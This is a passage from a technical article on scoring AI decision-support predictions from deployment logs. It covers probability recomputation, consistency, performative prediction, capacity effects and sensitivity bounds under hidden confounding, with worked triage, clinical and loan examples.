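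$$\frac{p}{q} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}.$$

In their measurements on a mixture-of-experts model, the size of $\varepsilon$ hardly depended on how confident the model was. But the same $\varepsilon$ changes the ratio much more when the recomputed probability is low. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the ratio is 1.02 for a recomputed probability of 0.99 and 2.37 for one of 0.2. In the second case the true sampling probability was 0.08, so the action should have a weight of 12 instead of 5. Recomputation is therefore least reliable for the unlikely actions that already have the largest weights.

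Errors also build up over long texts. If each token's probability is typically off by 1% in a random direction, the probability of a 500-token reply is typically off by about 25%. If every error went in the same direction, the reply's probability would be off by a factor of 145. Training methods often limit extreme ratios, which reduces variation but introduces bias. *Beyond Precision* found that such corrections sometimes only delayed the collapse of training. These three papers study training and don't measure how much recomputation distorts a score based on a deployment log.

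Landesberg and Narayan provide evidence closer to evaluation. Their experiment included an identical copy of the logging model, for which every weight should have been 1. The effective sample size was 26% of the log instead of 100%, which means the weights had a standard deviation about 1.7 times their average. They suggest several causes, including differences in how software splits text into tokens, variation in the provider's service, and rounding.

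Many organisations can't recompute probabilities. Landesberg and Narayan found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer teacher forcing for their chat models, and only one of the services hosting open models supported it reliably. Even with that service, they had to discard 39 of 5,000 prompts.

The better solution is to store the probability at the moment of sampling, as Yu and colleagues require for their method. It must be the probability used in the draw, because many systems adjust a model's probabilities with a temperature setting before sampling. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for two actions become 0.94 and 0.06. If the log stored the unadjusted 0.2, the rarer action would get a weight of 5 instead of 17.

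Without stored probabilities, the evaluator has to fit a model to estimate them. Ozolcer and Bae did this for their health coach, with an average calibration error of 0.157 for the choice of tool and 0.050 for the style of answer. An error of 0.157 can change the weights a lot. If the coach uses a tool with probability 0.30, the correct weight is 3.3, but an estimate of 0.46 gives 2.2 and an estimate of 0.14 gives 7.0. They multiplied the two fitted probabilities, so they also had to assume that tool and style were independent given the features in their model. They capped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them, but weights below the cap can still be wrong.

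### Checks on the weights

The quickest check is the average weight, counting overridden cases as zero. With correct weights, it should be close to 1 at every decision. In the example with red warnings it is 0.97, which few evaluators would question, even though the model has missed the main feature of the operators' behaviour. The evaluator has to calculate the average before any rescaling, because many estimators divide each weight by the average, which makes the new average exactly 1 however bad the model is.

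Covariate balance is more informative. The evaluator compares the weighted cases that remain after each decision with all the cases that reached it, because correct weights make the two groups alike in every logged feature. The comparison should cover whole distributions and important combinations, such as severe alerts on night shifts, because similar averages can hide differences. In the red-warning example, the average displayed risk is 38.6% among the weighted cases and 40% in the whole log, which looks acceptable. But red cases make up 28% of the weighted group and 33% of the log, and cases with a 40% risk make up 40% instead of 33%. In Keogh and van Geloven's scenario 6b, even comparing average marker values should have exposed the mistake, because the squared marker could not correct the difference between high and low values. Unlogged features may still differ between the groups even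 when all the logged ones are balanced.

The third check is to compare the conditional loss, weighting and doubly robust estimates. In the red-warning example, an outcome model with a separate failure rate for each displayed risk gives 40%, while the weighted estimate is 37.3%, so the evaluator has a reason to look for an error. But a disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, and it may be due to chance in a small log. Agreement can also mislead if the evaluator leaves the same curve or variable out of both models. The triage log without severity passes all three checks, even though its estimate of 17.8% is far too low.

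## Consistency and advice that changes outcomes

Even if the log records every confounder and the weight model is perfect, a score can be wrong when the logged action isn't the same as the action under the target policy. Consistency, the assumption that a case which received action $a$ shows the outcome $Y^a$, rules this out. The assumption only makes sense if $Y^a$ is a single value. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* splits this requirement in two. $Y^a$ must not depend on how a case came to receive the action, or on what happened to other cases. The violations Boyer and colleagues list include hidden versions of an action, interference between cases, and Hawthorne effects, in which people behave differently because they know someone is observing them.

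### One label for several acts

Suppose a security system advises operators to disconnect 1,000 infected laptops that are alike in every way that affects the outcome. Operators completely disconnect 500 within ten minutes. For another 300, they act hours later or cut only some of the connections, and they override the advice for the remaining 200. The infection spreads from 10% of the first 500 laptops and 30% of the next 300. If the log marks the advice as "followed" for all 800, their failure rate is 140 out of 800, or 17.5%.

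That figure is correct if operators will follow every recommendation with the same mix of prompt and late responses as now. But an organisation that wants software to disconnect laptops automatically needs the 10% figure for immediate disconnection. A system that correctly predicted this 10% would get an OE ratio of 1.75 and seem far too optimistic.

A more specific policy, "disconnect completely within ten minutes", corrects the error if the log records when and how fully operators complied. This policy also censors the 300 late or partial responses, so the propensity falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and each remaining record's weight rises from 1.25 to 2. Because speed is now part of the action, the estimate also assumes no unmeasured confounding between speed and the outcome. If analysts respond faster to the laptops that look worst, the weight model must include the information they saw.

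Some actions are hard to define more precisely. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* notes that donor livers differ in quality, so "transplant" covers treatments with different outcomes. An evaluator could restrict the policy to high-quality livers, but fewer transplants would match it, and no health system could follow it for everyone. The paper treats going without a transplant as a single treatment, but inaction in a deployment log can vary too, because an operator who closes an alert may forget about it or keep monitoring the machine.

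### Advice that works by another route

In the triage example, suppose an analyst sees a 60% risk on the screen, closes the case as advised, and then checks on it informally. If these checks prevent half of the failures in severe cases, the 100 closed severe cases produce 30 failures instead of 60. The weighted total is

$$\frac{30}{0.25} + \frac{54}{0.9} = 180,$$

or 18%. If the system closed cases by itself, nobody would read the number or check afterwards, and 30% would fail. Correct predictions for that situation would get an OE ratio of 0.60.

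The evaluator can redefine the action as "close the case and don't return to it" if the log shows who reopened which cases. If analysts had left only 20 of the 100 closed severe cases alone, the propensity would drop from 0.25 to 0.05 and the weight would rise from 4 to 20. If they had checked every severe case, the log would contain no evidence about severe cases that were closed and left alone.

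A prediction can also influence how people record the outcome. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, consider a tool that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. They list as a possible bias that a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient whom the tool had earlier rated as high-risk. Redefining the action doesn't fix this, so the evaluator needs an outcome that the prediction can't influence, or assessors who haven't seen the prediction. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, recommend such blinding for clinicians who audit AI output. They cite a study of mammogram readers in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

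An organisation can test whether predictions affect outcomes by assigning the predictions at random. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, give each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by the toss of a coin and compare the outcomes of the two groups. If the outcome rates are $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$, and $\bar\alpha$ is their average, their formula for the number of cases needed in each group simplifies to

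$$N = 7.68 \times \frac{\bar\alpha\,(1-\bar\alpha)}{(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)^2}.$$

For rates of 30% and 25%, this gives 613 cases per group. With that many cases, the expected difference only just reaches the 5% significance threshold, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly 1,250 per group. The test also assumes the effect is the same for every kind of case, so it could miss advice that helps some cases and harms others.

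A positive result doesn't prove that consistency fails, because the prediction may have changed the outcome only by changing the logged action, which weighting can handle. To isolate the prediction's other effects on the outcome, the experimenter would have to control the action as well as the prediction.

### Performative prediction

Computer scientists call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it describes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, mention forecasts of light traffic that attract drivers to a road.

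*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows when a forecast can be correct even though it influences the outcome. Suppose a government orders social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a Covid outbreak exceeds 50%, and an outbreak happens only if there is no distancing. A forecast above 50% then prevents the outbreak, while a forecast of 50% or lower lets it happen, so no single probability can be right. But a pair of conditional forecasts, "an outbreak without distancing, none with it", is correct whatever the government does.

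Counterfactual predictions are conditional in the same way, so a system can change what operators do without invalidating its score, as long as the forecast affects the outcome only through the action it is conditional on.

When it has other effects, the choice of system changes the outcomes that the evaluator measures. Perdomo and colleagues write the outcomes that follow from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$ as a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, and define the model's performative risk as its average error on that distribution:

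$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathrm{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

Here $Z$ is a case with its outcome, and $\ell$ measures the prediction error. They illustrate this with a biased coin. Each case has $X=1$ or $X=-1$, the model predicts a probability of $\tfrac12+\theta X$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$, where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the prediction's influence. Suppose $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2. When $\theta=0.25$, the model predicts 75% for cases with $X=1$, which matches the true rate. When $\theta=0.33$, it predicts 83%, but the true rate is 77%. The second model is miscalibrated, yet it has a better Brier score (0.183 against 0.188) because its more extreme predictions make the outcomes more certain and therefore easier to predict.

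Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. They warn that data collected under one model generally can't show how another would perform after deployment. Scoring system B on a log of system A's advice is therefore sound only if A's advice affected outcomes solely through the logged actions. Otherwise, B's score measures how well it predicts outcomes when operators are reading A's advice instead of B's.

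### Accurate models that do harm

Even when the influence runs entirely through a logged treatment, unadjusted accuracy can mislead. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that used to give radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it now reserves the therapy for those whom a model expects to survive six months. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but those are the tumours that respond best to radiotherapy. With equal numbers of both kinds and some invented survival rates, the result might look like this:

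| | Survival, slow tumours | Survival, fast tumours | Overall | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| After: only slow tumours treated | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |

The model's ranking improves because the hospital's decisions widened the gap the model had predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which treatment prevents the predicted harm and a useful model's AUC falls. They prove their results for a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one, so the exact conditions may not hold in more complicated settings.

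The model is no longer calibrated, however, because it still predicts 40% survival for fast tumours but only 20% of those patients now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment can't have changed any treatment that mattered. A loss of calibration could therefore mean that the model is doing harm or good.

The hospital could not have foreseen the harm by weighting the old log. That log can be used to evaluate predictions under the policy "treat everyone", and under that policy they are well calibrated. The hospital also needed predictions of survival without treatment. If a system had predicted 40% survival with radiotherapy and 20% without it, the hospital could have seen which patients it was about to harm, but it could not have tested the 20% prediction with the old log.

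Retraining can make the damage permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance of survival, just below a hospital's 10% threshold for a form of life support. The hospital withholds it and the patients die. A new version of the model, trained on these deaths, then predicts a 0% chance of survival for such patients.

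### Monitoring after deployment

In clinical monitoring, successful treatment more often makes a model look bad. In Feng and colleagues' readmission example, follow-up appointments for high-risk patients lower the model's positive predictive value, the share of high-risk predictions that come true.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated the size of this error in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When alerts raised the share of patients who received a preventive treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed positive predictive value had a relative error of about 65%, though the model had not changed. Their correction adds back the events that the alerts prevented. Suppose alerts go off for 20% of patients, 30% of those patients have the event, and the alerts have reduced events by 4 per 100 patients overall. Without the alerts' influence, the positive predictive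 value would be $0.30 + 0.04/0.20 = 50\%$.

The correction worked in the simulations, but it assumes that the model affects patients only through its alerts and the logged treatment. Ansari and colleagues conclude from this that outcomes among patients without an alert need no correction. That may be false on a ward with a fixed number of nurses, because nurses who respond to an alert have less time for other patients.

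Evidence from live systems is much weaker than the theory. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, published in January 2026, describes a model that predicts deaths after surgery. Its AUC fell slightly in live use, and clinicians documented some interventions based on its output. Both would be expected if staff were preventing predicted deaths, but the live patients also differed from those in the original data, so the study can't separate the two explanations for the drop.

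### Cases that share the same staff

In the triage log, operators sent 360 of 1,000 cases to human reviewers, who caught every problem. To score predictions for the policy "review every case", the organisation would give each of the 300 reviewed severe cases a weight of 1.33 and each of the 60 reviewed mild cases a weight of 10. The weights add up to 1,000, and the estimated failure rate is zero.

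But the reviewers have time for only 400 cases. If all 1,000 arrive and the reviewers take them in random order, 600 go through without a proper check, and 30% of those fail. The result is 180 failures, more than the 114 under the current practice of reviewing 36% of cases. A system that predicted no failures would get a perfect estimated Brier score of 0, while its true score would be 0.18. The log contains no sign of this problem, because the reviewers were never overloaded.

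Closing every case could overload the incident responders, who now deal with 114 failures and would have to deal with 300. The predicted number of failures might still be right, but the predicted damage from each one would probably be too low.

Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues (2024) analyse the same problem with queueing theory in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions*. Their main example is a programme in Kenya that contacts tuberculosis patients who stop confirming that they have taken their medicine. With a fixed number of support workers, the programme's effect starts to shrink once enrolment passes a threshold, because patients wait longer for a call. They recommend that trials report how quickly people received the service, since a promising result may not hold if the programme expands without adding staff.

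An evaluator can fix the policy's definition by specifying the level of service, as in "a reviewer checks every case within an hour". If the reviewers in the log met that standard, all 360 records still count and overlap falls only slightly. But the score then applies only to an organisation with about two and a half times as many reviewers. To score the policy with present staff, the evaluator has to compare whole weeks or teams with different workloads. A year's log then provides only 52 weeks to compare instead of tens of thousands of cases, and perhaps in none of those weeks did reviewers check nearly every case. Randomising whole teams could supply the missing evidence.

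### New versions of the system

An update to the AI system can change what it means to follow its advice. Suppose the first 1,000 cases in a log come from a version that recommends closing them, and the next 1,000 from a version that also lists two things to check first. The two sets of cases are equally severe, so the change of version doesn't confound the score. If 30% of closures fail with the first version and 20% with the second, pooling the log gives 25%, which is wrong for both versions.

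Such changes aren't always visible. Abou Mrad and colleagues, who study AI models that grade clinical text, count a vendor's update to the underlying model as a new version even when the product name stays the same. They cite an audit in which an AI judge went from confirming 9.3% of suspected errors to confirming 79.0% when only its instruction changed. An operator who followed "the judge's verdict" before and after such a change would have followed two different policies.

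Naming the version in the target policy makes the action well defined but excludes the records of every other version. With monthly updates, each version has about a twelfth of the cases in a year's log, and an unreleased version has none. The evaluator can instead define the action by what operators did, such as closing the case without further checks, and assume that it doesn't matter which version advised it. Comparing the weighted failure rates of identical actions across versions tests this assumption. A clear difference would be a reason not to pool the versions, although it could also come from a confounder missing from the log.

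## Bounding the score when confounding cannot be excluded

If an evaluator suspects that operators acted on information missing from the log, a single corrected score is hard to defend. Sensitivity analysis replaces the assumption that there is no hidden confounder with the assumption that any hidden confounder is no stronger than a stated limit. The evaluator then reports the range of scores possible within that limit.

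Sometimes the results give reason to suspect confounding. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, the Keogh and van Geloven method made one prediction model look miscalibrated in the same direction with every estimator and in both groups of patients. Treatment effects estimated under the same assumptions came out reversed, which suggested that some confounding remained.

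### Bounds that assume nothing

In the triage log with hidden severity, operators closed 640 of 1,000 cases, and 114 of those failed. Nobody knows how many of the 360 overridden cases would have failed if operators had closed them too. If none had, there would be 114 failures in total, and if all had, there would be 474. The failure rate under "close every case" is therefore between 11.4% and 47.4%, whatever the operators knew. Taufiq attributes bounds of this kind to Manski (1990) and notes that they can be conservative.

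The range is as wide as the share of overridden cases, here 36 percentage points, so a larger log doesn't narrow it. Long episodes make it much wider. If operators follow each of ten recommendations with probability 0.9, about 349 of 1,000 episodes follow the policy throughout. If 30% of those fail, the bounds on the failure rate are 10.5% and 75.6%.

Bounds without assumptions can still expose a very bad system. A system that predicts a 5% risk for every triage case must be too optimistic, because at least 11.4% of them would fail. To judge a system that predicts 20% or 30%, the evaluator has to assume something about the operators.

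### Limiting how much the hidden variable matters

The marginal sensitivity model, which Tan introduced in 2006, limits how far hidden information can change the odds of following the advice. Let $\pi(L)$ be the propensity given the logged variables $L$, and $\pi(L,U)$ the propensity given the hidden variable $U$ as well. The model assumes that

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \le \frac{\pi(L,U)}{1-\pi(L,U)} \Big/ \frac{\pi(L)}{1-\pi(L)} \le \Lambda.$$

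If $\Lambda = 1$, there is no hidden confounding. If $\Lambda = 2$, the hidden information can at most double or halve the odds.

In the triage log, the propensity without severity is 0.64, so each closed case has a weight of $1/0.64 = 1.5625$. The case counts as 1 for itself and 0.5625 for the overridden cases it represents. The hidden variable can multiply or divide only the second part by up to $\Lambda$. With $\Lambda = 2$, the correct weight of any closed case is between 1.28 and 2.13. The weights must still average 1.5625 because they must sum to 1,000, the number of cases that arrived.

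To find the highest possible failure rate, the evaluator gives all 114 failures the largest weight, so they count as 242 out of a total weight of 1,000. The 526 successes share the remaining 758, or 1.44 each, which is within the limits. To find the lowest rate, the evaluator gives the failures the smallest weight, so they count as 146. The failure rate is therefore between 14.6% and 24.2%.

If $p$ is the failure rate among the closed cases (17.8%), the highest failure rate that the model allows among the overridden ones is

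$$\min\left\{\Lambda p,\; 1-\frac{1-p}{\Lambda}\right\}.$$

The second term applies when $\Lambda$ is above 4.6, because the successes can't have weights below their own limit. The lowest rate is $p/\Lambda$. The table combines these rates with the 114 failures already in the log. Its last column gives the score for a system that correctly predicts a 30% risk for every case.

| $\Lambda$ | Failure rate if operators closed every case | OE ratio of a 30% prediction |
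|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8% | 0.59 |
| 1.5 | 15.7% to 21.0% | 0.52 to 0.70 |
| 2 | 14.6% to 24.2% | 0.49 to 0.81 |
| 3 | 13.5% to 30.6% | 0.45 to 1.02 |
| 5.3 | 12.6% to 41.9% | 0.42 to 1.40 |
| No limit | 11.4% to 47.4% | 0.38 to 1.58 |

These ranges leave out sampling error. With 640 closed cases, a 95% confidence interval would raise the upper limit for $\Lambda = 2$ from 24.2% to about 28%. More records would reduce the sampling error but would not narrow the ranges themselves.

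The range first includes the true rate of 30% at a $\Lambda$ of about 2.9, but severity is a stronger confounder than that. Operators close 25% of severe cases, which is odds of 1 to 3, while a propensity of 0.64 is odds of 1.78 to 1, so the ratio is 5.3. The two numbers differ because the bounds allow for the most harmful confounder of a given strength, one that perfectly predicts which cases would fail. Severity is a less accurate predictor, since 40% of severe cases would be fine and 10% of mild ones would not. In this example, it biases the estimate as much as a perfect predictor that changes the odds by a factor of 2.9.

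That number also means that 51.7% of the overridden cases would have failed if operators had closed them, which is 2.9 times the 17.8% failure rate among closed cases. Rambachan and colleagues prove that, for a yes-or-no outcome, the marginal sensitivity model limits this ratio of outcome rates to between $1/\Lambda$ and $\Lambda$. Managers may find it easier to judge whether overridden cases would fail three times as often as closed cases than to judge how a hidden variable changed the odds of a decision.

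Values of $\Lambda$ from different logs are hard to compare, because each covers only the confounding that its own log leaves unrecorded. When the triage log includes severity, the estimate is the correct 30%, but a further confounder with $\Lambda = 2$ would still allow anything from 20.7% to 36.6%. This range contains the correct value but is wider than the range without severity. A confounder's measured strength also depends on the sensitivity model. An older model by Rosenbaum compares two values of the hidden variable with each other rather than with the average. Under that model, severity has a strength of 27, because the odds of closing are 9 to 1 for mild cases and 1 to 3 for severe ones.

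### Making the range as narrow as the assumption allows

A bound is sharp if no tighter bound is valid under the same assumptions. The triage ranges are sharp only because the weights have to add up to 1,000. If an evaluator instead lets each weight vary separately and then divides by their sum, the range for $\Lambda = 3$ becomes 8.7% to 32.9%. The lower limit is impossible because 114 of the 1,000 cases have already failed, so no hidden confounder could bring the failure rate below 11.4%.

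*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) derives sharp bounds on the average outcome of a policy that chooses among any number of actions, such as closing, reviewing or escalating an alert. The method first bounds the average outcome for each kind of case and each action, then averages these bounds according to how often the policy takes each action in each kind of case. An earlier method by Kallus and Zhou searches numerically for the worst confounder, which Hess and colleagues describe as unstable. Their own formula avoids this search, and their estimator has the lowest variance an unbiased estimator can achieve. They designed it for choosing policies, but narrower bounds on average outcomes also give narrower bounds on the Brier score.

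### From missing outcomes to prediction scores

Rambachan and colleagues bound the scores of predictions directly. They start with the gap between the overridden and followed cases that look alike in the log:

$$\delta(L) = P(Y^a=1 \mid L, \text{overridden}) - P(Y^a=1 \mid L, \text{followed}).$$

If there is no unmeasured confounding, $\delta(L)=0$. When confounding cannot be excluded, the evaluator sets a lower and an upper limit for $\delta(L)$. If $m(L)$ is the failure rate among followed cases with a given $L$, the failure rate among all cases with that $L$ is $m(L) + (1-\pi(L))\,\delta(L)$.

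For a prediction $p$, the average squared error is $p^2$ plus the failure rate times $(1-2p)$. A higher failure rate therefore raises the error of predictions below 50% and lowers the error of predictions above 50%. To get the highest possible Brier score, the evaluator uses the upper limit of $\delta$ for predictions below 50% and the lower limit for those above. The calibration of each group of predictions can be bounded similarly. The AUC is harder to bound because it compares cases that fail with cases that don't, and the missing outcomes affect the size of both groups. Rambachan and colleagues bound the true and false positive rates used to compute the AUC with linear-fractional programming, a technique for optimising ratios.

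An evaluator can set the limits by assuming that overridden cases fail at between, say, half and twice the rate of similar followed cases. Rambachan and colleagues prefer limits on outcomes to limits on decisions because evaluators may find it hard to reason about how a hidden variable affected past judges, doctors or managers. This is harder still when several people contributed to each decision.

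Another way to bound the score uses a proxy outcome, one related to the real outcome and available for every case. For a refused mortgage, it might be whether the applicant later defaulted on a credit card. Suppose that in the triage log, a scan a week later agrees with the real outcome in 70% of closed cases and raises an alarm in 25% of overridden ones. If the scan would also be right for 70% of the overridden cases had they not been reviewed, their failure rate without review would be between $30-25=5\%$ and $30+25=55\%$. The rate for all cases is then between 13.2% and 31.2%. But we can't confirm from the log that the scan is equally reliable for both groups, and reviewers who cleaned up a machine before the scan would have changed the scan's result.

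An instrument, a variable that affects the decision but has no other connection to the outcome, can also narrow the range. One example is which analyst happened to receive a case. If one analyst closed 90% of their cases, and 24% of all their cases were closed and failed, the failure rate under "close every case" is between 24% and 34%. The evaluator calculates this range for each analyst and keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

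### An Australian bank

Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third were funded, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. They built a credit score from the funded loans and asked how accurate it would be for all applicants. They assumed that unfunded applicants were at least as likely to default as similar funded ones, and varied the limit on how much more likely they could be.

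With no hidden confounding, the score's average squared error was 0.143. If unfunded applicants could be up to twice as likely to default as funded ones, the error was between 0.138 and 0.182. The AUC was 0.637 with no hidden confounding, and between 0.575 and 0.705 if that ratio could reach 1.5.

These errors are puzzlingly high, since predicting a 2% risk for every funded loan would give an error of only about 0.020. The lower limit could fall below 0.143 only because the score gave some applicants a risk above 50%, which is strange when so few loans default. Perhaps the researchers used samples with extra defaults. The example is better evidence of how confounding widens a range than of how accurate the bank's predictions were.

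They also asked whether the score was less accurate for poorer applicants. Assuming no hidden confounding, the error was 0.169 for applicants below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. Allowing for confounding turns each error into a range, and the two ranges first overlapped when unfunded applicants could be 1.69 times as likely to default as comparable funded applicants. This ratio is a breakdown value, the smallest amount of hidden confounding that could overturn a conclusion. Breakdown values depend on the accuracy measure. The income groups differed little in AUC even under the assumption of no confounding, and a ratio of 1.25 was enough to make their AUC ranges overlap.

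### Small hidden influences in long episodes

Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, show that even slight confounding becomes severe when it affects every decision. In a version of their example, half of all episodes are bound to fail and the other half are bound to succeed, whatever anyone does. Operators have a faint sense of which is which. They follow each recommendation with probability 0.55 in the good episodes and 0.45 in the bad ones. The true failure rate is 50% under any policy, but the weighted log gives much lower estimates for "always follow the recommendation":

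| Decisions per episode | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 20 | 1.8% |

Among the episodes that keep to the policy, the ratio of good episodes to bad ones grows by a factor of 1.22 with each further decision. Nothing in the log lets the weights correct this. After ten decisions, an evaluator would estimate a failure rate of 88% for never following the advice and 12% for always following it, even though the advice has no effect.

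Bounds that allow for confounding at every decision quickly become useless for the same reason. Namkoong and colleagues therefore assume that confounding affects only one decision, at a known time. Their motivating example is sepsis, where a doctor's first choice about antibiotics may depend on conditions that nobody recorded, while later treatment follows a standard protocol. An organisation could make a similar assumption if an engineer uses judgement to decide whether an agent should start a repair and then follows a fixed checklist. The assumption would be wrong if the engineer could also stop the repair partway.

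There are two ways to calculate the bounds. The naive way multiplies or divides each record's weight by the full strength of the confounder. The tighter way also uses the fact that the hidden variable's effects must average out among patients with the same history, just as the triage weights must add up to 1,000. In a sepsis simulation with up to five decisions, giving antibiotics at the start was truly better, and the hidden confounder had a strength of 5 in Rosenbaum's model. The tighter bounds supported antibiotics up to a strength of 5.6, but the naive bounds did so only up to 1.75, well below the true strength.

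In one version of a second simulation, of speech therapy for autistic children, the standard estimate favoured the wrong treatment plan even though the confounding had a strength of only 2. The bounds for that strength showed that confounding alone could explain the plan's apparent advantage, which would have warned an analyst not to rely on the estimate.

Namkoong and colleagues leave open the case where two to five decisions are confounded, because their mathematical technique doesn't apply there. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes another restriction, under which the hidden variable is memoryless, meaning it can affect every decision but doesn't carry over from one to the next. This restriction would exclude the example above, where the same hidden fact influences the whole episode, as well as the case of an attacker who stays in a network for weeks.

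### Recovering a single value with extra variables

Some methods give a single estimate despite hidden confounding if the log contains the right additional variables. One kind uses a mediator, a variable through which the action has its whole effect on the outcome.

Suppose the triage team's review queue sometimes overflows, so that 72 of the 360 overridden cases never get a review. The overflow has nothing to do with how dangerous a case is. If 37 of the 72 cases fail, the evaluator learns that about 51% of overridden cases fail when nobody reviews them. Combining them with the closed cases gives

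$$0.64 \times 17.8\% + 0.36 \times 51.4\% = 29.9\%,$$

which is almost exactly the true rate, although severity is still missing from the log. The mediator here is whether a review took place.

*Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea to decisions that repeat indefinitely. Its example is a ride-hailing company that recommends discount programmes to customers. Staff sometimes intervene during storms or concerts, which the data doesn't record. The mediator is the discount the customer finally receives. In a simulation, the mediator method's error shrank towards zero with more data, while a standard doubly robust method's error did not.

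This approach adds assumptions that can't be verified from the log. The recommendation must affect customers only through the final discount, and the storm must not affect that discount except through the recommendation. The second condition would fail if the company also cut its other promotions during storms. In the triage example, if reviewers took the most alarming cases first, the 72 cases they never reached would be milder than the rest, and the estimate would be too low.

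Other methods, which Shi and colleagues mention briefly, use proxy variables for the hidden confounder. In a triage log without severity, these might be two imperfect signs of it, one connected with the operator's decision and the other with the outcome. An evaluator can use the relationship between the two signs to learn how severity distorted the estimate. This requires that the first sign have no direct connection with the outcome, that the second have none with the decision, and that together they carry enough information about severity. An evaluator who doubts that the log contains every confounder may have equal reason to doubt these conditions.

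### Which value of Λ to use

The main objection to sensitivity analysis is that nobody knows the right $\Lambda$ or can determine it from the log. Any result looks reliable if $\Lambda$ is small enough, but almost all stop looking reliable as it grows. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) leaves the choice to policymakers' prior beliefs, and Namkoong and colleagues recommend consulting experts such as the doctors who made the decisions.

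Benchmarking compares hidden confounders with logged ones. The evaluator leaves a logged variable out of the weight model and measures how much the odds change. Suppose the triage log records severity, and the organisation concludes from the 30% estimate that more than a quarter of cases would fail under full automation. A further hidden confounder with a $\Lambda$ of about 1.4 could bring the rate down to 25%. Leaving out severity gives a benchmark of 5.3, so a hidden variable much weaker than severity could overturn the conclusion.

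*Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (2026) applied this test to records of right heart catheterisation, in which doctors pass a tube into the heart to monitor very ill patients. The estimate suggested that the procedure reduced 30-day survival. At most nine of the 47 logged variables had a benchmark below the breakdown value, so a hidden confounder as strong as a typical logged one could explain the result away. The paper concludes that the data can't establish harm. The test is strict because each benchmark is the largest change that leaving out the variable causes for any patient, so a few unusual patients can make it high.

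Benchmarking is better at casting doubt on a result than at confirming one. Even if several logged variables are weak confounders, the missing variable may be a strong one. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) points out that inferring otherwise requires the strong assumption that hidden and logged variables are alike. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) also warns against using benchmarks to rule out confounding. This is a serious concern for deployment logs because the system already uses much of the logged information. Operators may override its advice because they noticed something unusual that no logged variable resembles.

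Researchers could also make a fragile result look strong by choosing weak variables as the benchmark, as McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024) warn in *Calibrated sensitivity models*. Leaving out one variable at a time is misleading when several carry similar information. If a log contains both a severity grade and an urgency grade, either can stand in for the other, and both benchmarks will be close to 1. Leaving out the two together solves this. McClean and colleagues also propose building the comparison into the model by assuming that hidden confounding is at most some multiple of measured confounding. The evaluator then has to state which variables define the benchmark, and the confidence intervals include the uncertainty in measuring it. McClean and colleagues found that including this uncertainty can make a result look either more or less robust.

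The other reply is to report the breakdown value and let readers judge whether it is plausible. Suppose the organisation would automate triage if fewer than 25% of cases failed. Without severity in the log, the estimated failure rate is 17.8%, but the upper limit reaches 25% at a $\Lambda$ of 2.1. Automation meets this standard only if the overridden cases would fail less than 2.1 times as often as the closed ones. Managers could reasonably doubt that, since operators are supposed to hold back the dangerous cases. They would be right in this example, where the true ratio is 2.9.

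Interpreting a breakdown value still takes judgement, but only about whether confounding could be that strong, which people who know the work can discuss. A range calculated at one convenient $\Lambda$ might not show how close the result is to changing.

### When the bounds can still rank two systems

An organisation that has to choose between two systems may not need to know either score precisely. For one case with outcome $Y$, the difference between the squared errors of systems A and B is

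$$(p_A-Y)^2-(p_B-Y)^2=(p_A-p_B)(p_A+p_B-2Y).$$

If two systems make the same prediction for a case, they get the same score on it whatever the outcome, so missing outcomes affect the comparison only where the systems disagree. If each system uses a single prediction for all cases, the one whose prediction is closer to the true failure rate scores better. The bounds can then rank the systems if every possible failure rate lies on the same side of the midpoint between the two predictions.

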